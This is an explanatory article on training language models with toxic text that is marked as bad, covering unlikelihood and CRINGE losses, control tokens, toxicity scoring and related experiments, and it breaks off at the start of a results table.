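# Training language models on bad text that is marked as bad: unlikelihood training, control tokens and conditional pretraining

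## How models pick up toxic language, and three ways to mark it

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a very large corpus, much of it from the web, which contains insults, slurs and threats. A developer can leave that text in, remove it, or keep it and mark it as bad, hoping the model will learn about the text without learning to produce it. The mark can be a penalty in the training objective, a tag in front of the text or a written comment on it. Most experiments with marking concern toxic language, which software can score in bulk.

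### Training on the next token

Ordinary training, which researchers call maximum likelihood, rewards the model for the probability it gave to the token that really came next. For a document x of n tokens, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each update raises the probability of the observed token and slightly lowers the probability of the others, because the probabilities at each position add up to one. Suppose the words "you are a complete" occur 100 times in a corpus and "idiot" follows 30 times. A model predicting from those four words alone maximizes the training objective by giving "idiot" a probability of 0.3. The objective has no term for whether a sentence is kind or true, so an insult counts as much as a recipe of the same length. Korbak, Shi and colleagues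 (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describe the result as imitation of internet text, including offensive comments.

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how much toxic text is in the data language models learn from. They ran a toxicity classifier (a model that scores how likely a text is to strike readers as rude, hateful or threatening) on the training corpus of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and on an open replica of that corpus. It flagged 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's corpus and 2.1 per cent of those in the replica. Although OpenAI had already blocked a list of offensive Reddit forums, GPT-2's corpus still held at least 63,000 documents that users had shared on forums Reddit banned or quarantined.

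Gehman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 further on toxic web documents and another on non-toxic ones. The original model had a 33 per cent chance of writing at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted attempts. That chance fell to 9 per cent after training on the non-toxic documents and rose to 93 per cent after training on the toxic ones. Both copies started from the same model, so the gap is good evidence that toxicity comes from the training text. However, the non-toxic documents did not fully undo the earlier training. When given toxic opening words, the copy trained on them still wrote something toxic within 25 attempts for 59 per cent of prompts, compared with 88 per cent for the original model.

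Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining is the long first stage on general text, midtraining is a shorter stage on selected material such as code, mathematics and instructions, and post-training turns the result into an assistant. Midtraining has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer documents, then supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. For the version with 7 billion parameters, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining, 150 billion for midtraining and the extension together, and 45 billion, less than 1 per cent of the total, for post-training. A developer can mark text at any stage, but most of the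 toxic text will normally be in the pretraining data.

### What a toxicity score means

Researchers took their definition of toxicity from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, a free web service for scoring comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw chose this definition because annotators found it easier to agree on than other terms for problem comments. Annotators still disagree a good deal. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that those who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment. The definition also concerns manner more than content, so a polite paragraph that insinuates something vile about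 an ethnic group can score low. Classifiers also tend to over-flag some dialects and mentions of identity.

Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It takes a short text and returns a number between 0 and 1. Detoxify, an open-source classifier from the company Unitary, does the same. Korbak and colleagues used a version called *unbiased-toxic-roberta*. Up to ten people rated each comment in its training data from "not toxic" to "very toxic", and the classifier was trained to predict their combined rating. Unitary warns that Detoxify is likely to class a comment with swear words as toxic, whatever the writer meant.

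The meaning of a Perspective score is less clear. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a test set in which half the comments were toxic, which is very unlike real corpora. For this reason, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reject the interpretation in Perspective's documentation, which a user quotes in a GitHub discussion, that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic. On the half-toxic test set, a score of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a text is toxic. If only 2 documents in 100 are toxic, and they otherwise resemble the test set, Bayes' rule turns the same score into odds of about one to twelve, or between 7 and 8 per cent. The 4.3 per cent for GPT-2's corpus is therefore the share of documents that score above 0.5, and the true share of toxic documents may be quite different.

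Comparisons between two models suffer less from this, provided that the same version of the same classifier scores both. Published work has not always met that condition. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change, and *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found 24 changes in a public benchmark's ranking after rescoring old outputs with a newer version. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will go out of service after 31 December 2026, and nobody will be able to rescore outputs with it after that.

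Agreement with human judges is weaker on machine-written text, which is the text that matters for these experiments. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 samples by hand, and agreed with Perspective on 88 per cent of the documents but only 80 per cent of the samples. Another problem is that Korbak and colleagues used Detoxify both to label their training text and to grade what the models wrote. Hartmann and colleagues object to this kind of double use in the case of Perspective, because it hides the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier rates a veiled threat as harmless, the model learns it as normal text, and the classifier then misses similar threats when it grades the model's output.

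### Measuring what a model writes

In the simplest test, the model gets no prompt, only the marker that opens a new document, and the researcher scores what it writes. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 such samples from each of their models and averaged the scores. The average for a small model after ordinary training was 0.0141. A low average can hide a few very toxic samples, so Gehman and colleagues took the highest Perspective score in each set of 100 unprompted samples. For GPT-2, these highest scores averaged 0.65.

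Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts to test models with a prompt, which is how people mostly use them. They took 100,000 sentences from the open web corpus, 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each in half. The first half, about twelve tokens long, is the prompt. Some 22,000 prompts score 0.5 or more and count as toxic, and the rest count as non-toxic. The model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all.

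Two numbers come out of this. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Take two prompts with four continuations each:

| Prompt | Scores of the four continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.62, 0.08 | 0.62 | Yes |
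| B | 0.03, 0.20, 0.12, 0.04 | 0.20 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.62 and 0.20, which is 0.41, and the toxicity probability is one half. The average of all eight scores is only about 0.16.

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. On toxic prompts, the figures rose to 0.75 and 0.88. The 0.48 means that about half of the non-toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, not that half of the continuations were toxic. If all prompts carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6 toxic continuations in 100 would be enough to produce that figure. Prompts differ, so the real rate was probably higher, but the figure is still high largely because each prompt got 25 attempts. Both measures rise with the number of attempts, so a figure from 25 continuations cannot be compared directly with one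 from 10.

### The conditions to compare

A developer who finds the sentence "Only an idiot would believe that" in a corpus has these options:

| Condition | What the developer does | What training then does |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Leaves the sentence as it is | Raises the probability of its tokens, as with any text |
| Filtered | Deletes it, often with the whole document | Nothing, since the sentence is gone |
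| Marked by a penalty | Keeps it and changes the objective for its tokens | Lowers their probability in that place |
| Marked by a tag | Puts a special "bad" token in front | Raises their probability after the "bad" token |
| Marked by a comment | Adds a short moral remark to the document | Teaches the remark as part of the text |

Researchers call the penalty unlikelihood loss and the tag a control token, and some call the written comment a reflection. If the training text was tagged, the developer later has the model continue from the "good" token.

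Filtering appears to have been the usual choice in practice. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found developers using word lists, toxicity classifiers and blocklists of web addresses, among other methods. They found no mention of a filtering strategy for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and few developers release the scripts others would need to repeat the filtering.

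### Recognising, being able to write, and tending to write

A model could learn three separate things from toxic text. It may learn to recognise it, which a researcher can test by asking for a classification. It may become able to write it, meaning that some prompt or a little further training will get the model to do so. And it may tend to write it when nobody has asked. A company that wants a model to moderate a forum needs it to recognise toxic text, but would rather it didn't write any unasked.

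A model can keep the ability to write toxic text while having a low tendency to do so. For example, a model that has learned from tags writes insults after the "bad" token but may still write almost none after the "good" token. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used loss masking instead to separate recognition from tendency. They left toxic tokens in the context but, in one form of the method, gave the model no training signal for predicting them, so it used them only to predict the harmless text that followed. They report that models became better at recognising toxic content without writing more of it, whereas removing the text altogether limits recognition.

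Unprompted samples measure a model's tendency to produce toxic text but reveal little about its ability to do so, so a low toxicity score on them is no evidence that the model cannot produce such text. Toxic prompts measure a mix of tendency and ability, because an abusive opening already pushes the model towards an abusive ending.

The central question about marking is whether a model trained on marked toxic text produces less toxic text than a model trained with that text filtered out. Many experiments instead compare marked with unmarked text, which can't answer this question. Suppose 14 in 1,000 samples are toxic after ordinary training and 2 in 1,000 after marking. Marking seems to have worked very well, but if the filtered model also produces 2, deleting the text would have worked equally well. If the filtered model produces 1, keeping the text made the model slightly worse. There is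 a sign that the marked examples taught the model to avoid toxic text, beyond the benefit of never seeing it, only if the filtered model produces more than 2. Filtering could plausibly match or beat marking, since it came first or second at reducing unwanted output across the three tasks that Korbak and colleagues tried.

Even if filtering and marking worked equally well, there would still be a reason to mark toxic text, because a filtered model has less chance to learn what it looks like. Comparing the two methods also needs care. Korbak and colleagues filtered by dropping whole documents with a poor average score, including their harmless sentences, and then trained on the remaining documents more than once to reach the same number of training tokens. Their filtered model therefore trained on less varied text than their tagged model, which could explain a gap between the two as easily as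 the tags could.

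## Unlikelihood training: lowering the probability of marked tokens

Unlikelihood training penalises a language model for giving probability to tokens it should avoid. The penalty lowers the probability of those tokens directly, whereas ordinary training lowers it only as a side effect. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* to stop models repeating themselves. Other researchers have since used it against contradictions, and Korbak and colleagues used it against toxic text in their pretraining experiments.

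### The loss

Suppose the model gives an unwanted token c the probability p. The unlikelihood loss for that token is

−log(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0, about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. Training makes the loss smaller, which here means making p smaller. Welleck and colleagues add the penalty to the ordinary loss at each position t:

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

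The first term is ordinary training, since minimising −log p is the same as maximising log p. The sum runs over all the unwanted tokens at that position, and the developer chooses the penalty's weight, α.

To reduce repetition, Welleck and colleagues treated every earlier token in the passage as unwanted, except the one that came next, so each position had a correct token as well as unwanted ones. With toxic text, the unwanted token is the one that came next, so the developer applies only the penalty to the marked text and ordinary training to everything else.

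This token-level version trains on human-written text. Models repeat themselves mostly when they continue from their own output, so Welleck and colleagues added a sequence-level version. The model is given the first 50 tokens of a passage and generates 100 more, and the loss penalises each token that belongs to a run of words the model has already generated. Generating text during training is slow, so they used this version only for the final 1,500 updates. About half of those updates used the sequence-level penalty, and the rest used the model's original loss.

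### What the penalty does to each token

A model first gives every token i in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit aᵢ, and then turns the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σ exp(aⱼ). Raising the unwanted token's own logit increases its probability at the rate p(1 − p). Raising the logit of another token i decreases it at the rate p × pᵢ. The loss itself grows with p at the rate 1/(1 − p). Multiplying these rates gives the gradient:

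- for the unwanted token: p
- for any other token i: −p × pᵢ / (1 − p)

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the unwanted token's logit falls in proportion to p. The other logits rise in proportion to their own probabilities, and these rises add up to p.

In an invented example, a model gives the following probabilities to the next word: 0.5 to an insult, 0.3 to a second insult with the same meaning, and 0.15 and 0.05 to two harmless words. The developer penalises only the first insult. The table shows two training steps, with a step size of 1 to make the changes easy to see.

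| Token | Probability at the start | First change in logit | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (penalised) | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Synonymous insult | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Harmless word A | 0.15 | +0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Harmless word B | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The synonym gains the most probability. After two steps it is more likely than the first insult was at the start, and the chance that the model writes one of the two insults has fallen only from 80 to about 75 per cent. Deleting the first insult and rescaling the other tokens would have given the synonym 60 per cent of the remaining probability. The penalty gives it about 67 per cent because more likely tokens get a larger boost.

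Penalising both insults at once doesn't move the synonym's logit in the first step, because its own penalty lowers it by 0.3 and the penalty on the first insult raises it by 0.3. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this problem is general. Penalising several tokens at once can raise or lower the logit of any one of them, depending on the others, and it raises the logits of unrelated tokens.

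The example assumes that training can move each logit separately. A real network computes all the logits from a shared internal state, so the logits of words with similar meanings often move together, and lowering one insult's logit may lower its synonym's too. Only an experiment can show how large the risk identified by the arithmetic is in a given model.

This gradient usefully shrinks as the token becomes less likely, so a token with a probability of 0.001 gets a push of only 0.001. If a developer instead reversed ordinary training and minimised log p, the push would be 1 − p, which is strongest when the token has almost disappeared, and the logit would keep falling for as long as training lasted. The drawback of the gentler penalty is that a rare insult stays rare instead of disappearing.

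### Results on repetition

Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on more than 100 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it openings from unseen articles and measured what share of the four-word sequences in its continuations were duplicates. In the main test, the model always chose its most probable next word, which is called greedy search. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen human text better.

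| Training | Share of repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.442 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 0.283 | 26.91 |
| Ordinary, then sequence-level penalty | 0.137 | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level penalty | 0.058 | 26.72 |
| Human text, for comparison | 0.006 | – |

The penalty reduced repetition, and the model predicted human text about as well as before. Crowdworkers who compared pairs of continuations preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary one in 41 of 50 cases. However, much of the repetition came from greedy search. When the ordinary model drew at random from its more probable words, its repetition score fell to 0.015 without any penalty. Crowdworkers preferred the penalised model to this version in only 59 per cent of comparisons, a margin small enough to be due to chance. A smaller group of language researchers preferred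 the penalised model in 83 per cent.

Welleck and colleagues also tried penalising a random tenth of the words the model wrote. On validation data this cut repetition from 0.429 to 0.253, compared with 0.130 when they penalised the actual repeats. A random word in a very repetitive text is often a repeat, which helps explain the result. A fall in bad output is therefore weak evidence that the marks were in the right places.

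Fine-tuning GPT-2 with unlikelihood training reduced repetition from 0.506 to 0.042, but perplexity was worse, at 18.49 compared with 15.82 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia text.

### Dialogue and contradictions

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the method to chatbots in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They fine-tuned a model trained on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments, using a separate penalty for each kind of fault. On a dataset of long answers to questions, a penalty on repeated phrases cut repetition within an answer from 0.617 to 0.055, and human judges preferred the new answers.

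Some faults worsened when others were reduced. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, a penalty on copying from the supplied text cut copying from 0.441 to 0.229, but repetition within replies rose from 0.014 to 0.037. At its strongest, a penalty on overused words reduced the most frequent words from 49 to 40 per cent of output, which matches human use. However, the rarest words rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for people, and perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4.

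The work on contradictions is closest to training on marked bad text, because people had labelled whole sentences as bad. Li and colleagues took pairs of sentences from an existing dataset, in which the second sentence agrees with the first, contradicts it or is neutral. They used ordinary training on the agreeing and neutral pairs, and penalised every token of the second sentence in about 110,000 contradicting pairs. They then measured the model's perplexity on unseen second sentences and how often it gave an acceptable sentence a higher probability than a contradiction.

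| Second sentence | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, with penalty | Preferred to a contradiction, ordinary model | Preferred to a contradiction, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Agrees, from another conversation | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradicts | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

The ordinary model assigned contradictions fairly high probabilities, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the many words they share with the first sentence. After the penalty they became very improbable. The model had also learned to use context. "I love running" had a perplexity of 227 when the first speaker disliked running and 3 when the speaker liked it. The good and bad sentences in the training data used much the same words, so the model could only tell them apart by their context. The effect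 was smaller in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5 and the model gave neutral sentences a higher probability than contradictions 70 per cent of the time, up from 37.

These results are limited because Li and colleagues scored existing sentences and didn't count contradictions in text the model wrote. Their ordinary model also hadn't trained on the agreeing and neutral pairs, so the comparison lacks a model trained on only the good pairs, as filtering would produce. Training on those pairs alone would hardly raise the perplexity of contradictions twentyfold, but it could explain part of the gain in the preference test.

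### Harmless words, confident tokens and missing replacements

When a developer marks a whole sentence as bad, the penalty also falls on its harmless words. For example, in "Only an idiot would believe that", the model might give "idiot" a probability of 0.05 and "would" a probability of 0.8, based on the words before each. The penalty pushes down on each word in proportion to its probability, so it pushes sixteen times as hard on "would" as on "idiot". Most of the training signal then teaches the model to avoid normal grammar after an insult rather than the insult itself.

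The damage from penalising harmless words depends on how much ordinary text the model trains on at the same time. Li and colleagues penalised every word of their contradicting sentences, and perplexity on normal dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9, but the perplexity of some good sentences rose by half, as the second row of the table shows. A developer can avoid the problem by penalising only the offensive words, as Wang and colleagues did in one form of their method, but this requires a label for every token, and toxicity classifiers normally score a whole text. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) raises this difficulty and proposes rewarding or punishing the whole text through reinforcement learning. Combined with the sequence-level penalty, the reward cut repetition in a small GPT-2 from 0.056 to 0.005. The paper leaves toxicity and bias for future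 work.

Unlikelihood training also pushes hardest against the tokens the model is most sure of, many of which are commas, spaces and the second halves of fixed phrases. The loss grows without limit as p approaches 1, but the gradient on the logit never exceeds 1, because the factor 1/(1 − p) from the loss cancels against the factor 1 − p from the softmax. In *Negative Self-Distillation*, Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) warn that both losses and gradients explode, though their appendix derives this same limit for the logits.

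Finally, the penalty contains no information about what the model should write instead. In Welleck and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary loss supplied a correct token at each position. Marked toxic text comes with no such replacement, so the probability removed from its tokens goes to others that were already likely, as happened with the synonym.

### Contrasting the bad token with another one

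*The CRINGE Loss* (2022), by Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, supplies a replacement. For each marked token c, the training procedure draws another token r from the model's own most probable predictions and compares the two logits:

log(1 + exp(a_c − a_r))

The gradient pushes the logit of c down and the logit of r up by the same amount, p_c / (p_c + p_r), and doesn't change the other logits. The model still trains on good text in the ordinary way. Jiang and colleagues had used a similar contrast to reduce repetition, but their version required the correct token. Adolphs and colleagues use the model's own prediction in its place.

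The quality of the guess depends on the quality of the model. In the example with two insults, the procedure would draw the synonymous insult as the replacement 60 per cent of the time, so the synonym would still gain most on average. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model good enough to produce reasonable alternatives. They also repeat the process by having the trained model generate new replies, labelling them good or bad with a classifier, and training again with these replies added. If the model has switched to another insult, the second round can penalise that one too, provided the classifier recognises it.

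The test used BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters, which replied to toxic comments while a classifier judged its replies. In normal conversation, its replies overlapped slightly more with human ones than before, for every method in the table.

| Model | Replies to toxic comments judged safe |
|---|---|
| BlenderBot before this training | 59.4% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 86.7% |
| CRINGE loss, one round | 94.5% |
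| CRINGE loss, repeated | 99.9% |

The gap between the unlikelihood loss and one round of CRINGE is fair evidence that the contrast helps, since both models trained on the same examples. The 99.9 per cent figure deserves more caution, because the classifier that graded the replies had also labelled the extra training data. Adolphs and colleagues report that a separate check with Perspective supported the result. Safe replies also weren't always sensible. For example, the trained model answered one obscene comment by saying it was sorry and asking whether the user had any pets.

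Adolphs and colleagues' table also has no model fine-tuned on the good replies alone, the most important comparison for judging marking. Without it, we can't tell how much of the rise from 59.4 to 86.7 per cent came from the penalty and how much from seeing better replies.

### Limiting the penalty

Pei and colleagues, who study mathematical reasoning, handle harmless words and confident tokens differently. A model solves a problem and then writes an instruction that would make a solver careless, such as an order to skip a particular check. A frozen copy of the model scores each token of the solution with and without the careless instruction. The gate G is the amount by which the instruction raises the token's probability, or zero if it lowers it. A comma is about as likely either way, so its gate is close to zero and it gets almost no penalty.

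For the remaining tokens, they replace −log(1 − p) with 1/(2 − p), which stays between 0.5 and 1. The push on the logit becomes

G × p(1 − p) / (2 − p)²

This is largest when p is two thirds and falls back to zero as p approaches 1. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 points for one with 4 billion and 6.0 points for one with 8 billion.

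The gate still gave tokens that only carry style between 2.6 and 3.5 times the average weight of tokens that carry the mathematics, although a rival method did worse, at 5.4 times. Pei and colleagues also found that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage worked nearly as well as a careless instruction, so it is less certain that the gate picks out faulty reasoning in particular.

They didn't test toxicity, where the bounded penalty could work poorly. In a stock insult, the offensive word is often the one the model predicts most confidently. When that word's probability is 0.99, the bounded penalty's gradient on the logit is less than a hundredth of the original penalty's, so training would do little to suppress the most predictable insults.

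### Likelihood displacement in preference training

A related failure occurs in post-training, where developers often show a model two answers to the same prompt and train it to favour one. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Its loss depends on the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. For example, if the probability of the preferred answer falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and that of the rejected answer from 0.25 to 0.03, the ratio between them rises from 2 to 10 and the loss falls, but the total probability of all other answers rises from 0.25 to 0.67.

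In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the preferred answers while the loss improves. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but they call it catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

To find the cause, they reduced the problem to one prompt and single-token answers. They gave the model a statement, and it had to answer whether it agreed. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes", which did no harm.

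Their explanation is that a model represents each token as a vector, so training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state along the difference between the two vectors. Whatever the words have in common, including much of their negative meaning, cancels out. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and any token whose vector lies along it gains probability.

The same thing happened with full answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They prevented the fall by removing the training pairs whose preferred and rejected answers had the most similar internal representations in the model. This worked better than adding ordinary training on the preferred answers.

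Unlikelihood training is less exposed to this than DPO, because its ordinary term rewards the model for giving good text a high absolute probability. But that term covers only the text in the training set, and in marked text, the probability taken from penalized tokens can still move to any other token. More recent experiments by Pei and colleagues suggest that a penalty also needs something to limit other changes to the model. Their full loss includes a small term that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original. Without this term, the model drifted sharply away from the original and training collapsed after about 120 steps. The gate's average value dropped steeply at the same point, which they take as a sign that it had stopped picking out the right tokens.

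## Control tokens: learning good and bad text as separate distributions

Control tokens tag the training text without changing the loss, so the model trains on all of the text in the ordinary way, including any insults. Researchers call this conditional training because the model learns which text is likely to follow a given control token.

### The algorithm

For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues proceeded as follows:

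1. A program splits each document into sentences.
2. Detoxify gives each sentence a toxicity score.
3. Sentences on the clean side of a threshold get a "good" token in front, and the others get a "bad" token. A random 1 per cent of sentences get neither.
4. The model trains to predict everything, including the control tokens.
5. To generate text, the developer supplies the marker that opens a document, followed by the "good" token. The developer also sets the probability of both control tokens to zero, so that the model can't write them itself.

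Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds on the Detoxify score and settled on 0.00056, which is so strict that a sentence scoring 0.01 is marked as bad. The "bad" token therefore means something closer to "not among the cleanest sentences" than to "toxic".

They left some training sentences untagged because a model trained only on tagged text is worse at predicting plain text. After its first sentence, the model would normally write another control token, but they blocked both tokens during generation, so every later sentence is untagged, as only 1 per cent of training sentences were. For Python code, which they tagged line by line, they blocked only the "bad" token, let the model write "good" before each new line and deleted those tokens afterwards.

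### From source codes to quality labels

The idea of tagging pretraining text at scale comes from *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019), a Salesforce model with 1.63 billion parameters. Its training data was 140 gigabytes of text, and each training sequence began with a code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. Given the opening "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream after the Horror code and a satisfied customer's comment after the Reviews code. Reviews also carried a rating, and a rating of 1.0 in the prompt produced a complaint. For web pages, the code was the page's address, and the model could also write from invented addresses. Changing the year in a made-up CNN address from 2007 to 2014 changed the American president in the story from Bush to Obama.

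Korbak and colleagues based the control token on a quality score instead of the text's source. They also put it at the start of each sentence rather than the start of the document, which they found worked substantially better.

A model that has learned the probability of a text x given a code c can also run the calculation backwards with Bayes' rule:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

Keskar and colleagues used this to rank the likely sources of a sentence, giving every source the same prior probability p(c). For "Global warming is a lie." the top source was a Reddit forum for unpopular opinions. Removing the full stop changed it to a forum for simple explanations, so the method is sensitive to trivial changes. With "good" and "bad" as the codes, the same calculation would let the model detect toxic text, which a model trained on filtered text can't do directly. Keskar and colleagues also warn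 that their model has no measure of whether a statement is right or wrong. A "good" token has the same limitation, because its meaning comes entirely from the text that follows it in training.

### Why the good token and a filter have the same target

Let p(x) be the share of the corpus made up of the sentence x. Bayes' rule gives its share of the text after the "good" token:

p(x | good) = p(good | x) × p(x) / p(good)

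When a threshold sets the labels, p(good | x) is either 1 or 0. Conditioning on good then gives the bad sentences probability zero and divides the probability of every other sentence by p(good), so their relative frequencies don't change. Filtering the bad sentences out of the corpus gives the same distribution.

Take an invented corpus of 1,000 sentences, of which 800 count as good:

| Sentence | Copies | Share of corpus | After "good" | In the filtered corpus | After "bad" |
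|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is closed. | 500 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0 |
| I disagree with you. | 300 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| You are an idiot. | 150 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Get lost, moron. | 50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two columns also match when some labels are wrong. If the classifier labels 30 copies of "You are an idiot" as good, the insult makes up 30 of 830 sentences, or 3.6 per cent, both after the "good" token and in the filtered corpus.

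The training objective splits in the same way. For single sentences, the total that training maximises is

Σ log p(x | good) + Σ log p(x | bad) + Σ log p(c)

where the first sum runs over the good sentences, the second over the bad ones and the third over all the tags. A model trained on the filtered corpus maximises the first sum alone. Nothing in the other two penalises an insult after the "good" token, as the unlikelihood loss would. Any difference between the tagged model and the filtered one must therefore come from the effect of the bad sentences, and of predicting the tags, on parameters that the good sentences also use.

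Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, takes a similar view of alignment in general. He treats it as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence, and presents conditional training as a simple way to implement this. On that view, filtering is another way to reach the same posterior, so we would expect the two methods to perform equally well.

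### Where the two can come apart

The tie holds for a model with unlimited data and enough capacity to learn both distributions perfectly, but real models have neither. Abusive sentences contain grammar, names and facts that also help to predict civil text, so the tagged model can learn from material missing from the filtered model's training data. The tagged model also trains on insults marked with the token for bad text, which might help it distinguish rare civil sentences from unwanted ones.

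Sharing can also do harm. If the model in the example followed the tag in 95 per cent of its sentences and ignored it in the rest, it would still write insults 1 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.2), whereas a model that had learned the filtered corpus perfectly would write none.

The two methods also judge different units of text, which the table doesn't account for. Korbak and colleagues' filter dropped every document with an average score above 0.00078, so one sentence scoring 0.5 would be enough to remove a document unless about 640 perfectly clean sentences surrounded it. The filter therefore deletes nearly every exchange in which somebody answers an insult politely. Sentence tags keep these exchanges, with "bad" before the insult and "good" before the answer, so the model can learn how civil text follows abuse.

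To use that lesson, a developer would put the "bad" token before an abusive prompt and the "good" token before the reply. In their adversarial tests, Korbak and colleagues put the "good" token before the prompt, so abusive prompts followed a token that rarely preceded abuse in training.

Scoring sentences one at a time also mislabels sentences that are bad only in context. "Exactly, and his brother is the same" looks harmless alone, so it gets a "good" token even when it follows a slur, and the model learns agreement with the slur as good text.

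Tagging each sentence also produces a different mix of opening sentences than filtering whole documents does. Suppose two harmless first sentences, A and B, are equally common, and the second sentence is good 90 per cent of the time after A but only 50 per cent after B. If a filter keeps only documents in which both sentences are good, 64 per cent of the remaining documents start with A (0.9 / 1.4). A model trained on tagged sentences, and given a "good" token before each sentence it writes, starts with A only half the time. It therefore starts with B more often than a model trained on the filtered documents would, and relies on the second "good" token to keep the next sentence from being bad.

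### Reward tokens in fine-tuning

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) added control tokens to an already pretrained model, a large version of GPT-2, and trained it on text it wrote itself. First, the model continues prompts from a set of 85,000 in RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scores the continuations for toxicity. Quark then sorts all the continuations collected so far into five equal groups, from most to least toxic, and marks each continuation with its group's token. The model trains on all five groups with the ordinary loss plus a small penalty for moving its predictions away from those of the original GPT-2. In the next round, it writes after the token for the least toxic group, which adds cleaner text to the collection.

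Each group is relative to the rest of the collection, so the meaning of its token changes as the collection gets cleaner. Even when given the token for the worst group, the model produced less toxic text as training went on.

On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, Quark lowered the toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.035, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, lowered it to 0.044. The perplexity of the output, measured with a larger GPT-2, rose from 11.3 to 12.5 with Quark and to 14.3 with PPO. Human judgments are an important check on the toxicity results because Perspective supplied both the training signal and the grades. In paired comparisons, human judges found Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 per cent of cases and more toxic in 7 per cent. This agrees with the direction of Perspective's scores, but the judges saw no difference in most pairs.

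Lu and colleagues also trained versions on the cleanest group alone, which amounts to filtering. These results are from validation prompts:

| Training text | Reward token | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
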